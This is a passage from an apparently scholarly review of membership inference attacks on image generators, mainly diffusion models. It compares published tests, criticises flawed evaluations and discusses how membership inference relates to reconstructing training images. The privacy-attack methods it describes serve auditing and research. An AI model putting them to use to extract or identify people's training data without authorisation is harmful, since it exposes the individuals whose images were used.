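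DIME's formula transferred across models in these experiments, but Do and Alabi retuned its settings for each model, using labelled images from that model. We therefore don't know how well DIME would work on Guided Diffusion with the settings from CIFAR-10, which is the situation a tester with no known members would face. The most revealing timesteps did differ between the two.

Both models are also U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink the image in stages and then enlarge it again, so their designs differ only modestly despite the large difference in scale.

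### One attack for every kind of generator

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to cover far more designs with an attack that needs only finished images from the generator. The attacker collects these images, gathers an auxiliary set of similar images that the model probably didn't train on, and trains an ordinary image classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier groups an image with the generated ones, the attacker infers that it was in the training set. Once the classifier is trained, the attacker can check any number of images without querying the generator again.

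This works on GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models because they all produce images. Zhang and colleagues ran it on ten tasks, including colouring black-and-white photographs and enlarging small ones. They report AUCs above 99% for diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, and above 90% for several other systems. It can also work with few generated images. With 100, the AUC on a CelebA model was 70.3%, and the gains levelled off at about 700.

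In these experiments, however, members and non-members came from different collections. For the models trained on CelebA, the non-members were faces from UTKFace. Even if a generator had learned what CelebA pictures look like in general without memorising any of them, its output would still resemble CelebA more than UTKFace, and the classifier would still sort the two collections almost perfectly.

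Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment that separates these explanations, with both groups taken from CelebA. The AUC fell to 54.5% on one diffusion model and 54.3% on another, which is close to guessing. SecMI scored slightly lower on the same models, at 51.6% and 51.9%.

The attack may still help a photographer find out whether a model trained on her collection as a whole, if her pictures have a distinctive style. It gives very little evidence of whether the model trained on one picture rather than a similar one. The attack applies across generators because it uses the general resemblance between their outputs and their training data, but this resemblance leaves out most of what identifies an individual training image.

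### Latent diffusion models

The largest known effect of design comes from the autoencoder in latent diffusion models. Rao and colleagues ran five tests on two models trained on ImageNet: Guided Diffusion, which works on pixels, and a latent diffusion model. They used the same 3,000 members and 3,000 held-out images for both.

| Test | AUC, pixels | AUC, latents | TPR at 1% FPR, pixels | TPR at 1% FPR, latents |
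|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60.38% | 47.90% | 7.00% | 0.60% |
| PFAMI | 72.22% | 48.76% | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| PIA | 66.44% | 56.80% | 9.93% | 2.13% |
| SecMI | 82.55% | 56.85% | 34.73% | 2.33% |
| SimA | 89.77% | 56.14% | 21.73% | 1.97% |

SimA ran on both models with the same formula, but on the latent model it found only about 2% of members, where guessing would find 1%. The mathematics of the ideal denoiser holds for both latents and pixels, so the theory alone would not have predicted such a weak result on the latent model.

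The comparison uses the same images and testing code for both models, but different teams trained them, with different networks and training schedules, so the latent model might simply have memorised less. To examine the autoencoder more directly, Rao and colleagues trained a series of small latent diffusion models on CIFAR-10.

They began with the autoencoders, which were VAEs trained to minimise

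reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

This is the usual VAE objective with an adjustable weight, β, on the KL penalty. A larger β leaves less capacity to encode details specific to each image. Rao and colleagues tried ten values of β between 0 and 1, trained each autoencoder for 120 epochs and froze it. They then trained a diffusion model on its latents for 2,048 epochs to cause memorisation.

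Going from no penalty to a very small one made members easier to detect. Beyond that, the AUC fell steadily as β rose. The quality of the generated images barely changed until β was much larger, so over some range a stronger penalty reduced leakage with little apparent loss of quality.

Another version of the experiment included a discriminator, as in a GAN, which pushed the autoencoder to produce sharper reconstructions. This also made membership tests less effective and improved the generated images.

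These results suggest that the autoencoder affects what a membership test can detect. A plausible explanation is that compression discards the fine detail that distinguishes a training image from its neighbours, although this doesn't account for the initial rise in AUC. The evidence on image quality is weaker because Rao and colleagues measured quality with only 1,000 generated images per model. Compression may also affect tiny CIFAR-10 images differently from large photographs or scans.

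Latent diffusion models can still be vulnerable. Rao and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion separately on three image collections, so the autoencoder was the same each time. When they supplied the captions, SimA's AUC was 93.0% for the model fine-tuned on 416 Pokémon pictures, 67.8% for 2,500 MS-COCO photographs and 63.4% for 10,000 Flickr30k photographs. Training repeatedly on a small set can evidently outweigh whatever protection the autoencoder gives. The medical models that reproduced patients' scans in the study by Dar and colleagues were also latent diffusion models.

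A low score on a latent model may therefore mean that the model memorised little, or that it memorised a lot in a form the test can't detect. A gradient-based attack on the same model could help distinguish these cases, but Pang and colleagues ran GSA only on pixel-based models.

### Transformers and token-by-token generators

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, have replaced the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and lets every patch influence every other. In *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) extended both ReDiffuse and existing tests to diffusion transformers, and report that ReDiffuse consistently outperformed the earlier methods. They also found that its results depended little on how much noise the service adds before denoising, which is useful when the caller can set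 the amount only roughly.

This is encouraging for the portability of the tests, but it doesn't show whether transformers leak more or less than U-Nets. Answering that would require training both on the same images, with the same autoencoder and for the same number of epochs, and tuning the test equally carefully on each. An auditor comparing two hospitals' generators needs the same controls. If one hospital trained for twice as long or had a tenth as many scans, the auditor can infer little from the difference in AUC about whose design is safer.

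SimA, PIA and DIME can't run on generators that build an image token by token, because such generators don't predict noise. The natural substitute is the training loss computed from the token probabilities. The argument of Sablayrolles and colleagues would also cover that loss if their assumption about training held.

Zhang and colleagues did include one such generator, VQGAN, which they group with the GANs although it uses a transformer to produce images token by token. Their attack reached an AUC above 90% on it, but the non-members again came from a different collection. Comparing this figure with SimA's 89.77% on Guided Diffusion can't show which model leaks more, because the attacks, the access and the held-out images all differ.

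## Checking whether a membership result is real

A membership test can score well just by telling two collections apart, as the attack by Zhang and colleagues did with CelebA and UTKFace. To guard against errors like this, a tester should:

1. draw members and held-out images from one source;
2. train a blind baseline, a classifier that tries to separate the two groups without using the model;
3. tune the test on one half of the images and report results on the other half;
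4. state how often the model saw each training image.

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, showed how badly published tests can do under these conditions. Their benchmark, CopyMark, has five setups. Two copy the evaluations in earlier papers, and the other three use models that Liang and You say were trained on each image only once, with held-out images from the same or a similar source. The last three columns give the AUC of each test.

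| Model | Members | Held-out images | Passes over the data | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | CelebA | FFHQ | 500 | 61.3% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION | MS-COCO | 1 | 69.9% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION | LAION | 1 | 52.3% | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog | MS-COCO | 1 | 50.0% | 51.8% | 50.3% |
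| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru | HakuBooru | 1 | 50.1% | 50.5% | 49.8% |

LAION is the huge collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. FFHQ contains faces, CommonCatalog contains openly licensed pictures, and HakuBooru contains comic art.

### Drawing both groups from one source

The two Stable Diffusion rows use the same model and the same training set. With MS-COCO photographs as held-out images, SecMI had an AUC of 0.70 and found 28.9% of members at 1% FPR. With held-out LAION images, the AUC was 0.52 and SecMI found 1.3%. Most of the first result therefore came from differences between LAION and MS-COCO, not from memorization of particular images.

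Differences in date can have the same effect. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) compared research papers posted in February and March 2023 in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to one conference. A new camera could similarly make a photographer's later pictures differ from earlier ones.

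Drawing members and non-members from the same source isn't always enough, because the source may hold several images of the same person. A model that has learned someone's face could respond to a held-out photograph of them as it would to a member. In one experiment on CelebA, Do and Alabi therefore put all of each person's photographs on the same side of the split. A hospital with several scans per patient should split by patient for the same reason.

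### Training a blind baseline

If members and held-out images come from the same source, a blind baseline should do no better than guessing. If the baseline does better, a membership test's score is evidence about the model only if it beats the baseline's score.

Das and colleagues built blind baselines for eight published evaluation sets, seven of text and one of captioned images. On every set, the baseline beat the best published membership test, even though that test could query a model.

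The image set, LAION-mi, shows how hard it is to match two groups after the fact. Its creators took held-out images from the non-English part of LAION, machine-translated the captions into English and filtered the images for quality. They kept examples that a classifier could not easily distinguish from members. Das and colleagues ignored the images and searched the captions for characters and short phrases that were much more common among members. Flagging captions that contained them caught 8.9% of members at 1% FPR, whereas the best membership test had caught 2.5%. The creators had matched the groups on average, but TPR at 1% FPR depends on unusual cases, some of which were still easy to spot.

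Liang and You trained their blind baseline on the images alone. It separated CelebA from FFHQ almost perfectly and beat every membership test on both of the older setups. It also revealed problems with two of the new setups. With CommonCatalog and MS-COCO, it flagged 88.0% of members and only 15.6% of held-out images, although they call the difference between the two datasets minor. On HakuBooru, where they report picking both groups at random from one collection, it flagged 42.0% of members and 30.6% of held-out images. With 2,500 images in each group, a gap of more than about three points would be unusual in a random split, so these groups probably differ too.

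Those leftover differences don't change the verdict on SecMI, PIA and PFAMI, which stayed close to guessing anyway.

### ImageNetV2 as a held-out set

The results for Guided Diffusion, the large pixel-based model, also depend on a separately collected held-out set. The members come from ImageNet and the held-out images from ImageNetV2, whose creators later tried to repeat ImageNet's collection process with images from the same years. Small departures from that process can still make the two sets distinguishable, and Das and colleagues cite the ImageNetV2 paper as evidence that an indistinguishable copy is hard to build.

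Running the same images through another model provides a partial check. SimA had an AUC of about 90% on Guided Diffusion, but Rao and colleagues got only 56% on a latent diffusion model with the same member and held-out images. This near-chance result makes it unlikely that the two sets differ so much in content that any denoiser would separate them.

It doesn't rule out a difference in fine detail. For instance, if the collections were resized or compressed differently, a pixel-based model could respond to the traces while the autoencoder in a latent model discarded them. A better check would be to run SimA on a pixel-based model trained on neither collection. An AUC near 50% would suggest that the score doesn't respond to the difference between them.

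The near-chance result also doesn't show that latent models keep their training data private. In a revised version of their paper, Rao and colleagues trained a latent model on 100,000 ImageNet images and held out another 100,000 from the same collection. SimA's AUC was 69.6%. On a latent model trained on half of CIFAR-10, its AUC was 89.3%, and the version of SimA that averages over 30 noised copies found 41.7% of members at 1% FPR.

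### Tuning on one half and testing on the other

A test's score partly reflects luck if it comes from the same images used to pick the test's best settings. The effect is small for a test with one threshold. Liang and You set SecMI's threshold to give a 1% FPR on one group of LAION images, and the same threshold gave 0.88% on a fresh group.

Tests that train a classifier can fail much more badly. In all five setups, GSA, the gradient-based attack, perfectly separated members from held-out images on the data used to train its classifier. The table shows the results of GSA1, the faster version, on images the classifier had not seen, with a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of held-out images. The gap is the share of members flagged minus the share of held-out images flagged.

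| Model and held-out images | Members flagged | Held-out images flagged | Gap | Blind baseline's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, FFHQ | 95.2% | 1.2% | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| Stable Diffusion, MS-COCO | 85.9% | 9.7% | 76.2 | 78.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION | 70.2% | 27.0% | 43.1 | 6.5 |
| CommonCanvas-XL, MS-COCO | 89.1% | 31.3% | 57.8 | 72.4 |
| Kohaku-XL, HakuBooru | 56.7% | 41.9% | 14.8 | 11.4 |

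A test that flags 27 of every 100 unused images can't show that a particular image was used in training. Still, GSA1 did far better than the blind baseline on Stable Diffusion with held-out LAION images. Gradients may contain some real evidence about pre-training data, or they may capture the remaining difference between English and translated LAION better than a small image classifier does. The other four setups offer little support for the first explanation, since GSA1 either did worse than the blind baseline or barely beat it.

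### When published scores disagree

Rao and colleagues reported a TPR of 35.86% at 1% FPR for SimA on CIFAR-10 in the first version of their paper, but Do and Alabi got 14.07% in the DIME paper. Do and Alabi tuned on one half of the images and tested on the other, which they call stricter than the earlier protocol. The split can't explain the gap, because Rao and colleagues also used a split in their revised paper and still got 35.67%.

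Both teams attacked the same public model with the same 25,000 members and 25,000 held-out images. Joseph and Hoshen trained their own model, also on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Test | AUC: Rao and colleagues | AUC: Do and Alabi | AUC: Joseph and Hoshen | TPR at 1% FPR: Rao and colleagues | TPR at 1% FPR: Do and Alabi | TPR at 1% FPR: Joseph and Hoshen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 84.47% | 84.38% | 85.39% | 23.83% | 6.59% | 7.35% |
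| PIA | 92.03% | 88.58% | 91.90% | 29.27% | 14.20% | 25.80% |
| SecMI | 89.84% | 88.51% | 88.24% | 33.16% | 10.45% | 10.20% |
| SimA | 90.23% | 90.43% | – | 35.67% | 14.07% | – |

The AUCs mostly agree to within a point or two, but the detection rates differ by a factor of two or three. Each test half contains about 12,500 held-out images, so chance can't explain that difference, but the choice of timestep might. Do and Alabi chose the timestep with the highest AUC, which need not be the best at 1% FPR, whereas Rao and colleagues say only that they chose the "best-performing" one. Do and Alabi also rewrote the code for every test.

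Rao and colleagues' result for SecMI is the outlier. Duan and colleagues, who created the test and released the model, reported 9.11%, close to the other two results. The higher figures deserve some caution until someone runs both sets of code side by side.

The disagreement also affects DIME's apparent advantage over SimA. With 31 queries, DIME found 50.77% of members. That is about three times the 16.14% that Do and Alabi measured for SimA averaged over 30 copies, but Rao and colleagues report 44.64% for that version of SimA, which would leave DIME only slightly ahead.

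### How often the model saw each image

Many published results come from models that Liang and You call over-trained, meaning the developer made hundreds of passes through a small training set. Joseph and Hoshen found 62.31% of members on a CIFAR-10 model that had been trained on each image about 4,000 times. For their uncaptioned tests on MS-COCO, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 150,000 steps on 2,500 photographs, or at least 60 passes. They call this the "overfitting" setting in their appendix.

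A large pre-trained model may have trained on an image only once. Liang and You argue that the loss on that image then falls so little that random noise in the measurement can hide the change.

However, the number of passes alone doesn't predict the result. Three teams ran the loss test on models trained on STL10-U. The first two pass counts below are based on an assumed batch size of 128 images, the size Joseph and Hoshen used.

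| Team | Training images | Passes | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do and Alabi | 10,000 | about 230 | 97.95% |
| Rao and colleagues | 50,000 | about 46 | 79.31% |
| Joseph and Hoshen | 50,000 | about 4,000 | 64.15% |

The first two models trained for the same number of steps, and the one with fewer images leaked more, as expected. But the third model saw its images far more often than either and leaked least. Joseph and Hoshen mirrored images at random during training, which can hide members from loss-based tests. This may partly explain the low leakage if the other teams did not mirror their images. A useful report therefore gives the size of the training set, the number of passes through it and any changes made to the images during training.

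### Newer tests on pre-training data

Most of the newer tests, including DIME and temporal self-calibration, have not been evaluated under conditions like CopyMark's. SD-MIA is an exception because Qi, Wang and colleagues designed it for pre-training data (*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, 2026). The tester rewrites the candidate's caption in several ways, generates ten images from each version and measures how closely the best matches resemble the candidate. If the model has associated the caption with one training image, slightly reworded captions should still produce images similar to it.

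The table compares AUCs on the original Stable Diffusion v1.5. All three teams took members from LAION and held-out images from its translated part, though they filtered the images differently.

| Test | Liang and You | Rao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | – | 37.4% | 53.8% |
| SecMI | 52.3% | 58.2% | 52.1% |
| PIA | 53.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| PFAMI | 51.0% | 40.8% | – |
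| SimA | – | 63.7% | – |
| ReDiffuse | – | – | 50.0% |
| Pang and Wang's test | – | – | 60.3% |
| SD-MIA | – | – | 65.9% |

SD-MIA clearly beat the other tests in its own paper, but it found only 13.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate, a more lenient limit than the usual 1%. Pang and Wang's test, which had an AUC of 0.95 on fine-tuned models, reached 60.3%. PIA's results range from 48% to 64% on nominally the same task, so SD-MIA's two-point lead over the best PIA result means little.

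An AUC far below 50% is a warning sign, because training on an image shouldn't make a model worse at denoising it. The loss test's 37.4% suggests that the held-out images were easier to denoise. If Rao and colleagues had reversed the rule and called high-loss images members, the AUC would have been 62.6%, almost as high as PIA's 63.8%, the best result in that column. A difference between the collections can therefore produce a signal about that large, so we can't tell how much of PIA's result reflects membership.

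The same problem affects the tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Qi and colleagues used LAION images as members and Flickr pictures from 2025 as held-out images. They report that a classifier could barely tell the two groups apart. Yet SecMI's AUC was 34.7%, so reversing its rule would give 65.3%, close to SD-MIA's 66.9%. They also tested three commercial generators, but outsiders can't confirm which images those companies trained on.

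Captions are another possible source of error, because SD-MIA relies on them and Das and colleagues found that some LAION-mi members can be identified from their captions alone. Qi and colleagues partly addressed this concern by replacing the original captions with machine-written ones. SD-MIA then did slightly worse but still beat a rival method that used only images.

SD-MIA looks much stronger on collections than on single images, with an AUC above 95% for sets of 30. This could help a photographer who suspects that a company trained on her entire portfolio. However, combining images also magnifies differences between collections that have nothing to do with membership. If scores are independent and normally distributed, a difference that gives an AUC of 55% for single images gives about 75% for sets of 30. A result on sets therefore needs to be compared with a blind baseline that is also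 computed on sets.

### What a flagged image is worth

The chance that a flagged image is a member depends on the base rate, π, the share of candidates that are members, as well as on the TPR and FPR:

P(member | flagged) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

DIME's best CIFAR-10 result is a TPR of 50.8% at 1% FPR. If an auditor tests 100,000 images and half are members, the test flags about 25,400 members and 500 non-members, so a flagged image has a 98% chance of being a member. If only one image in a thousand is a member, the test flags about 51 members and 999 non-members, and a flagged image has a 5% chance of being a member.

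The next table adds three results for the original Stable Diffusion v1.5. SD-MIA's row uses 5% FPR and the others use 1%.

| Test and result | Half are members | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME on CIFAR-10, TPR 50.8% | 98% | 85% | 34% | 5% |
| PIA, Rao and colleagues, TPR 4.2% | 81% | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |
| SD-MIA, Qi and colleagues, TPR 13.7% | 73% | 23% | 3% | 0.3% |
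| SecMI, Liang and You, TPR 1.3% | 56% | 12% | 1% | 0.1% |

The base rate has to come from other evidence. The starting probability may be high if an image's web address appears in a published list that the developer used, and very low if the image merely resembles others on the web.

The FPR must also be measured on images similar to those in question. A test with a 1% FPR across a varied collection may have a much higher rate on plain skies or simple logos. Establishing a low rate also takes many images. If a test flags none of 300 images that were not used in training, its true FPR could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

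### Evidence in copyright and data-protection disputes

Liang and You argue that membership tests are not realistic evidence in copyright lawsuits. They read US and EU law as requiring a claimant to prove copying by showing that the defendant's work is substantially similar to original parts of their own. A membership test gives only a yes-or-no answer, with no image to compare.

Their objection is strongest when the claim concerns what the model generates. If the claim is that a company copied the work to train on it, the work's presence in the training set is directly relevant. The weakness then is the test's reliability, which their own results show is a serious problem for pre-trained models.

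Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that identifying a single copyrighted image as a member would prove unauthorised use. This holds only if the identification is certain. Suppose a photographer tests 200 pictures at a 1% false positive rate and the company used none of them. If errors are independent, the test has an 87% chance of flagging at least one.

She would have a better case if she tested 200 published pictures alongside 200 from the same shoots that were never published and that the company couldn't have found online. If the test flagged 20 of the published pictures and two of the unpublished ones, chance would be a poor explanation. The company could still object that she published her best pictures and that the test responds to whatever makes them better. A blind baseline trained on other photographs from the same shoots, published and unpublished, would help answer that objection.

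Joseph and Hoshen acknowledge that a negative result doesn't settle a dispute over deleted data. With DIME's rates on CIFAR-10, an image that had a 50% chance of being a member before the test still has a 33% chance if the test doesn't flag it. With SecMI's rates on Stable Diffusion, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%.

A regulator deciding whether a model counts as anonymous can get the list of training images from the developer, so the regulator doesn't need to infer membership or guess a base rate. The regulator needs to know whether an outsider could identify members. A single well-controlled test that identifies them is evidence against the claim of anonymity, but a failed test is much weaker evidence for it, because another test might succeed.

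## How membership inference relates to model inversion

Rao and colleagues suggest that membership inference may be the easier part of model inversion, because a membership test starts with a candidate image, while inversion has to find one. They add that "without successful MIA [membership inference attack], model inversion is impossible". If this were always true, an auditor who found that every membership test failed on a model could also rule out extraction. Whether it is true depends on what "inversion" and "successful" mean.

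### Four meanings of inversion

| What the attacker recovers | What the attacker starts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown attribute | The rest of a person's record | A patient's gene variant, worked out from their drug dose and other medical facts |
| A typical member of a class | The name of the class | A face that a recognition system would label as a given employee |
| A training example | Nothing, or perhaps a caption | A near-copy of a patient's scan |
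| A latent code | The whole image | The starting noise from which a generator would produce a given photograph |

Researchers use "model inversion" for several different tasks. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses it for inferring attributes. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) uses it for inferring attributes and recovering typical class members, and calls the recovery of training examples "reconstruction". Rao and colleagues use "model inversion" for the recovery of training data, but some of the papers they cite are about finding latent codes for GANs.

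The search for a latent code is the only kind of model inversion that isn't about training data. People usually do it to edit a photograph, and it can work on photographs the model wasn't trained on. SecMI's jumps from a clean image to timestep 100 are the first part of this search in a diffusion model.

Recovering a typical class member matters mainly for classifiers, because a generator with class labels produces one on request. A typical member is sensitive only if the class is narrow, such as photographs of one person.

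### Inferring an unknown attribute

Suppose a model predicts a patient's drug dose from several medical facts, including which of two equally common variants of a gene the patient has. The attacker knows the real dose and all the other facts, but not the variant. The attacker runs the model once with each variant and chooses the variant whose predicted dose is closer to the real one.

Yeom and colleagues worked out how well this attack does when the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If switching the variant changes the prediction by τ, the attacker guesses correctly with probability

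Φ(τ / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An overfitted model makes smaller errors on training patients than on others. The table takes σ = 1 for training patients and σ = 2 for everyone else.

| Change in prediction, τ | Correct for training patients | Correct for other patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

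When τ is 10, an attacker using inversion in this sense can infer almost anyone's variant but learns very little about who was in the training set. This is because the model has learned a real relationship between gene and dose, which also holds for patients outside the training data. Salem and colleagues note that people disagree about whether such an inference is a privacy breach, since it affects people whose data the developer never used.

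To isolate the risk to people in the training set, Yeom and colleagues measure an attack's attribute advantage as the difference in the last column. With this definition, every attribute attack is also a membership test. The tester hides the attribute, lets the attack guess it and calls the record a member if the guess is right. When τ is 2, this test has a true-positive rate of 84.1% and a false-positive rate of 69.1%, so its membership advantage is 15 points, the same as the attribute advantage.

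The conversion also works in reverse, but the advantage shrinks. An attacker who has a membership test picks one of the attribute's m possible values at random, completes the record with it and runs the test. If the test returns "member", the attacker answers with that value, and otherwise gives no answer. They pick the right value one time in m, so the attribute advantage is 1/m of the membership advantage. With two possible gene variants, a membership advantage of 60% becomes an attribute advantage of 30%. Salem and colleagues state that this result requires the known facts and the attribute together to determine the whole record.

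A better version tries all m values, keeps those the test flags and guesses whichever is most common in the population. In Yeom and colleagues' experiments, this attack often beat an earlier attribute attack by a wide margin when the model was heavily overfitted.

Trying every value is infeasible if the unknown attribute is part of a picture. Half of a CIFAR-10 image consists of 1,536 numbers with 256 possible values each, so m is about 10³⁶⁹⁹. The image-completion experiment in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* avoided this by generating candidate completions with the model and using the loss only to rank them.

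### Two candidates or ten billion

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2023) describes membership inference and reconstruction as a single game. The challenger picks one of M candidate records at random, adds it to a training set whose other records the attacker knows, and trains a model. The attacker sees the model and guesses which candidate the challenger picked.

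This is a strong form of membership inference when there are two candidates, reconstruction when there are a huge number, and attribute inference when the candidates differ in only one attribute. The formula for the attacker's advantage is the same as in the membership game, but the baseline is the success rate of always guessing the most likely candidate.

Guo and colleagues then apply Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess correctly with a given amount of information. If all M candidates are equally likely, an attacker who is right with probability s must get at least this many bits from the model:

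log₂ M − h(s) − (1 − s) · log₂(M − 1)

where h(s) = −s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s). To be right 90% of the time, the attacker needs at least 0.53 bits when there are two candidates. When the candidates are all the ten-digit numbers, the attacker needs 29.4 bits.

This supports the view that membership inference is easier. A model that leaks 0.53 bits could allow 90% accuracy in the game with two candidates, but at most about 2% in the game with ten billion. A 2% success rate would still be alarming for a secret ten-digit number. It could arise if one training run in 50 produced a model that leaks the number and the other runs produced models that leak nothing.

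### Attackers who know different things

Salem and colleagues prove a version of the claim that inversion requires membership inference. Suppose an attacker knows every training record except one and can reconstruct the missing record with probability γ. Given two candidates for the missing record, an attacker with the same knowledge can guess which is correct by running the reconstruction and choosing the candidate closer to the result. If a successful reconstruction has an error of less than half the distance between the candidates, the guess is right whenever the reconstruction succeeds. The membership advantage is therefore at least 2γ − 1, or 80% if the reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time.

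The result depends on both attackers having the same knowledge. Salem and colleagues give a simple counterexample for when they don't. Each of n people contributes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the "model" is just the total. If n is 10,000, one person's contribution changes the total by at most 1, while random variation typically changes it by about 50. A membership attacker who sees only the total and one candidate record has an advantage of at most 1/√n, or 1%. But if the other attacker knows 9,999 of the contributions, they can subtract those from the total and recover the last one exactly.

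This example shows that a low membership score does not guarantee protection against a better-informed attacker. The usual attack on an image generator is different, because the person attempting extraction knows less than the person testing a given image.

Secret knowledge can matter even more. Yeom and colleagues describe a dishonest developer who uses a secret key to turn each training example into several artificial ones, and trains on both. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but anyone with the key can transform a candidate in the same way and check whether the model gives the planted answers. Yeom and colleagues built image classifiers like this and recovered membership with little loss of accuracy, even when the models generalised well. An ordinary loss test could miss this. "Without successful membership inference" would therefore have to mean that no possible test works,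 and an auditor cannot establish that by trying five published tests.

Salem and colleagues show how to turn any membership test into a reconstruction attack. The attacker picks one possible record at random and outputs it if the test classifies it as a member. The reconstruction advantage is the membership advantage divided by the number of possible records. For ten-digit numbers, even a perfect test gives an advantage of one in ten billion, so the attack has little practical use. Levi and Dagan use a membership test much more effectively by running it on every candidate.

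### A membership test that recovers training data

Levi and Dagan prove their theorem for the following game, where n is the size of the training set and δ is a small number that controls the chance of failure:

1. The attacker designs a family of data distributions. Chance picks one of them, and the attacker learns which.
2. The attacker draws N = n²/δ candidates from that distribution. From now on, the data distribution is a random pick from this list.
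3. The challenger draws n training examples from the list and trains a model on them.
4. The attacker runs a membership test on every candidate and outputs the ones it flags.

The theorem requires the test to flag, on average, at least a fraction q of the training examples. Its false-positive rate must be of order δ²/n², and δ must be small compared with q. Then, with probability 1 − O(δ), everything the attacker outputs is a real training example, and the expected number of examples recovered is of order n · q.

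The proof has to rule out two kinds of failure. The challenger might draw the same candidate twice, in which case there would be fewer than n different examples to recover. The probability that all n draws differ is at least

(1 − n/N)ⁿ ≥ 1 − n²/N = 1 − δ

The test might also flag a candidate that isn't in the training set. The chance of this is at most the number of candidates times the false-positive rate:

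(n²/δ) · (δ²/n²) = δ

If neither failure occurs, the attacker outputs exactly the training examples that the test flags. The expected number recovered is at least n · q minus n times the probability of a failure.

If n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, and we ignore the constants that the theorem leaves open, the list has ten million candidates, of which about one in 10,000 is a training example. To keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.1, the test needs a false-positive rate of about one in a hundred million. If it flags half of the training examples, the attacker recovers at least 500 − 200 = 300 of them on average.

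Published tests are far from meeting this requirement. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker would get about 100,000 false alarms. With DIME's best result on CIFAR-10, the test would also flag about 508 real training examples, so only about one in 200 flagged candidates would be genuine. Researchers' usual datasets are also too small to confirm the required rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below one in a hundred million takes about 300 million held-out images with no false alarms, and the CIFAR-10 evaluations used at most 25,000.

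### The attacker designs the data

The theorem applies when the attacker chooses the data distribution and has the full list of candidates, and when the membership test works on data drawn from that list. A hospital's patients don't come from a distribution the attacker chose, so the theorem does not show that an attacker can recover the scans the hospital used. Levi and Dagan call their results worst-case statements and say the results don't show that any particular model is vulnerable.

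They also explain why the attacker needs this power. Suppose everyone knows the data distribution in advance. The developer can then prepare an answer that suits it before seeing any data. When the training data arrive, the developer checks whether their average fits the distribution. If it does, the developer publishes the prepared answer, which reveals nothing about individual examples except that the check passed. If it doesn't, the developer trains as usual.

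Levi and Dagan prove that, for a simple estimation problem and a large enough training set, this method is accurate on every distribution and safe on the one distribution known in advance. A theorem about all accurate training methods therefore has to let the attacker choose a distribution to suit the method.

### Why a search needs good candidates

There are too many possible images to list. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of different images has 7,399 digits. Most of these images look like static, and no one has a complete list of the ones that don't.

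For an attacker who would settle for a near-copy of a training example, Levi and Dagan suggest testing a grid of points spaced so that every possible example lies close to one of them. The membership test must then also flag near neighbours of training examples, and the grid is small enough to search only if the data have few dimensions. Even with two brightness levels per value, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ images of CIFAR-10 size. Levi and Dagan acknowledge that they have no complete theorem for continuous data.

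In a second theorem, the attacker avoids the long list by computing candidates from the trained model. The task is to estimate the average direction of the data, where each example is a list of d positive or negative values of equal size. The attacker designs n²/δ categories of examples. Each category fixes a few of the values and divides the others into about d^(1/4) blocks, with all values in a block having the same sign. For each block, the attacker computes a suitably weighted sum of the corresponding numbers in the trained model, and the sign of the sum gives the sign of the block. This produces one complete candidate per category, so the attacker doesn't have to go through the enormous number of examples each category contains. They then run a membership test on each candidate.

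With this method, the attacker recovers a constant fraction of the training examples from any learner that is accurate on all distributions, again on data the attacker designed. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁸, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 training examples, each example would need 10²⁴ values, ignoring constants, while a 512 × 512 colour photograph has fewer than a million. The theorem also assumes that the training problem is convex, which roughly means that its loss has a single valley. Training a neural network is not convex.

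Levi and Dagan suggest that natural images have a similar structure, since people could sort them by three-word descriptions such as "plumber eating spaghetti". To use such a description, an attacker also needs to learn from the model which picture of a plumber it was trained on. A text-to-image model provides something like this information when it has tied a caption to a single training image, because the caption then produces a near-copy.

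Another possible shortcut with grey-box access is to start from random pixels and keep adjusting them to lower the membership score. With SimA, this search could stop at a false positive halfway between training images, where real photographs seldom fall. The score is also unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. A false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to the rate among images that a search selected for their low scores.

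The generator is a much better source of candidates. Its sampling process follows the noise predictions towards images that resemble the training data, and an image it has memorised may appear repeatedly. A membership score can then help the attacker pick out the copies from a large but finite set of outputs.

### Near-chance averages and extracted images

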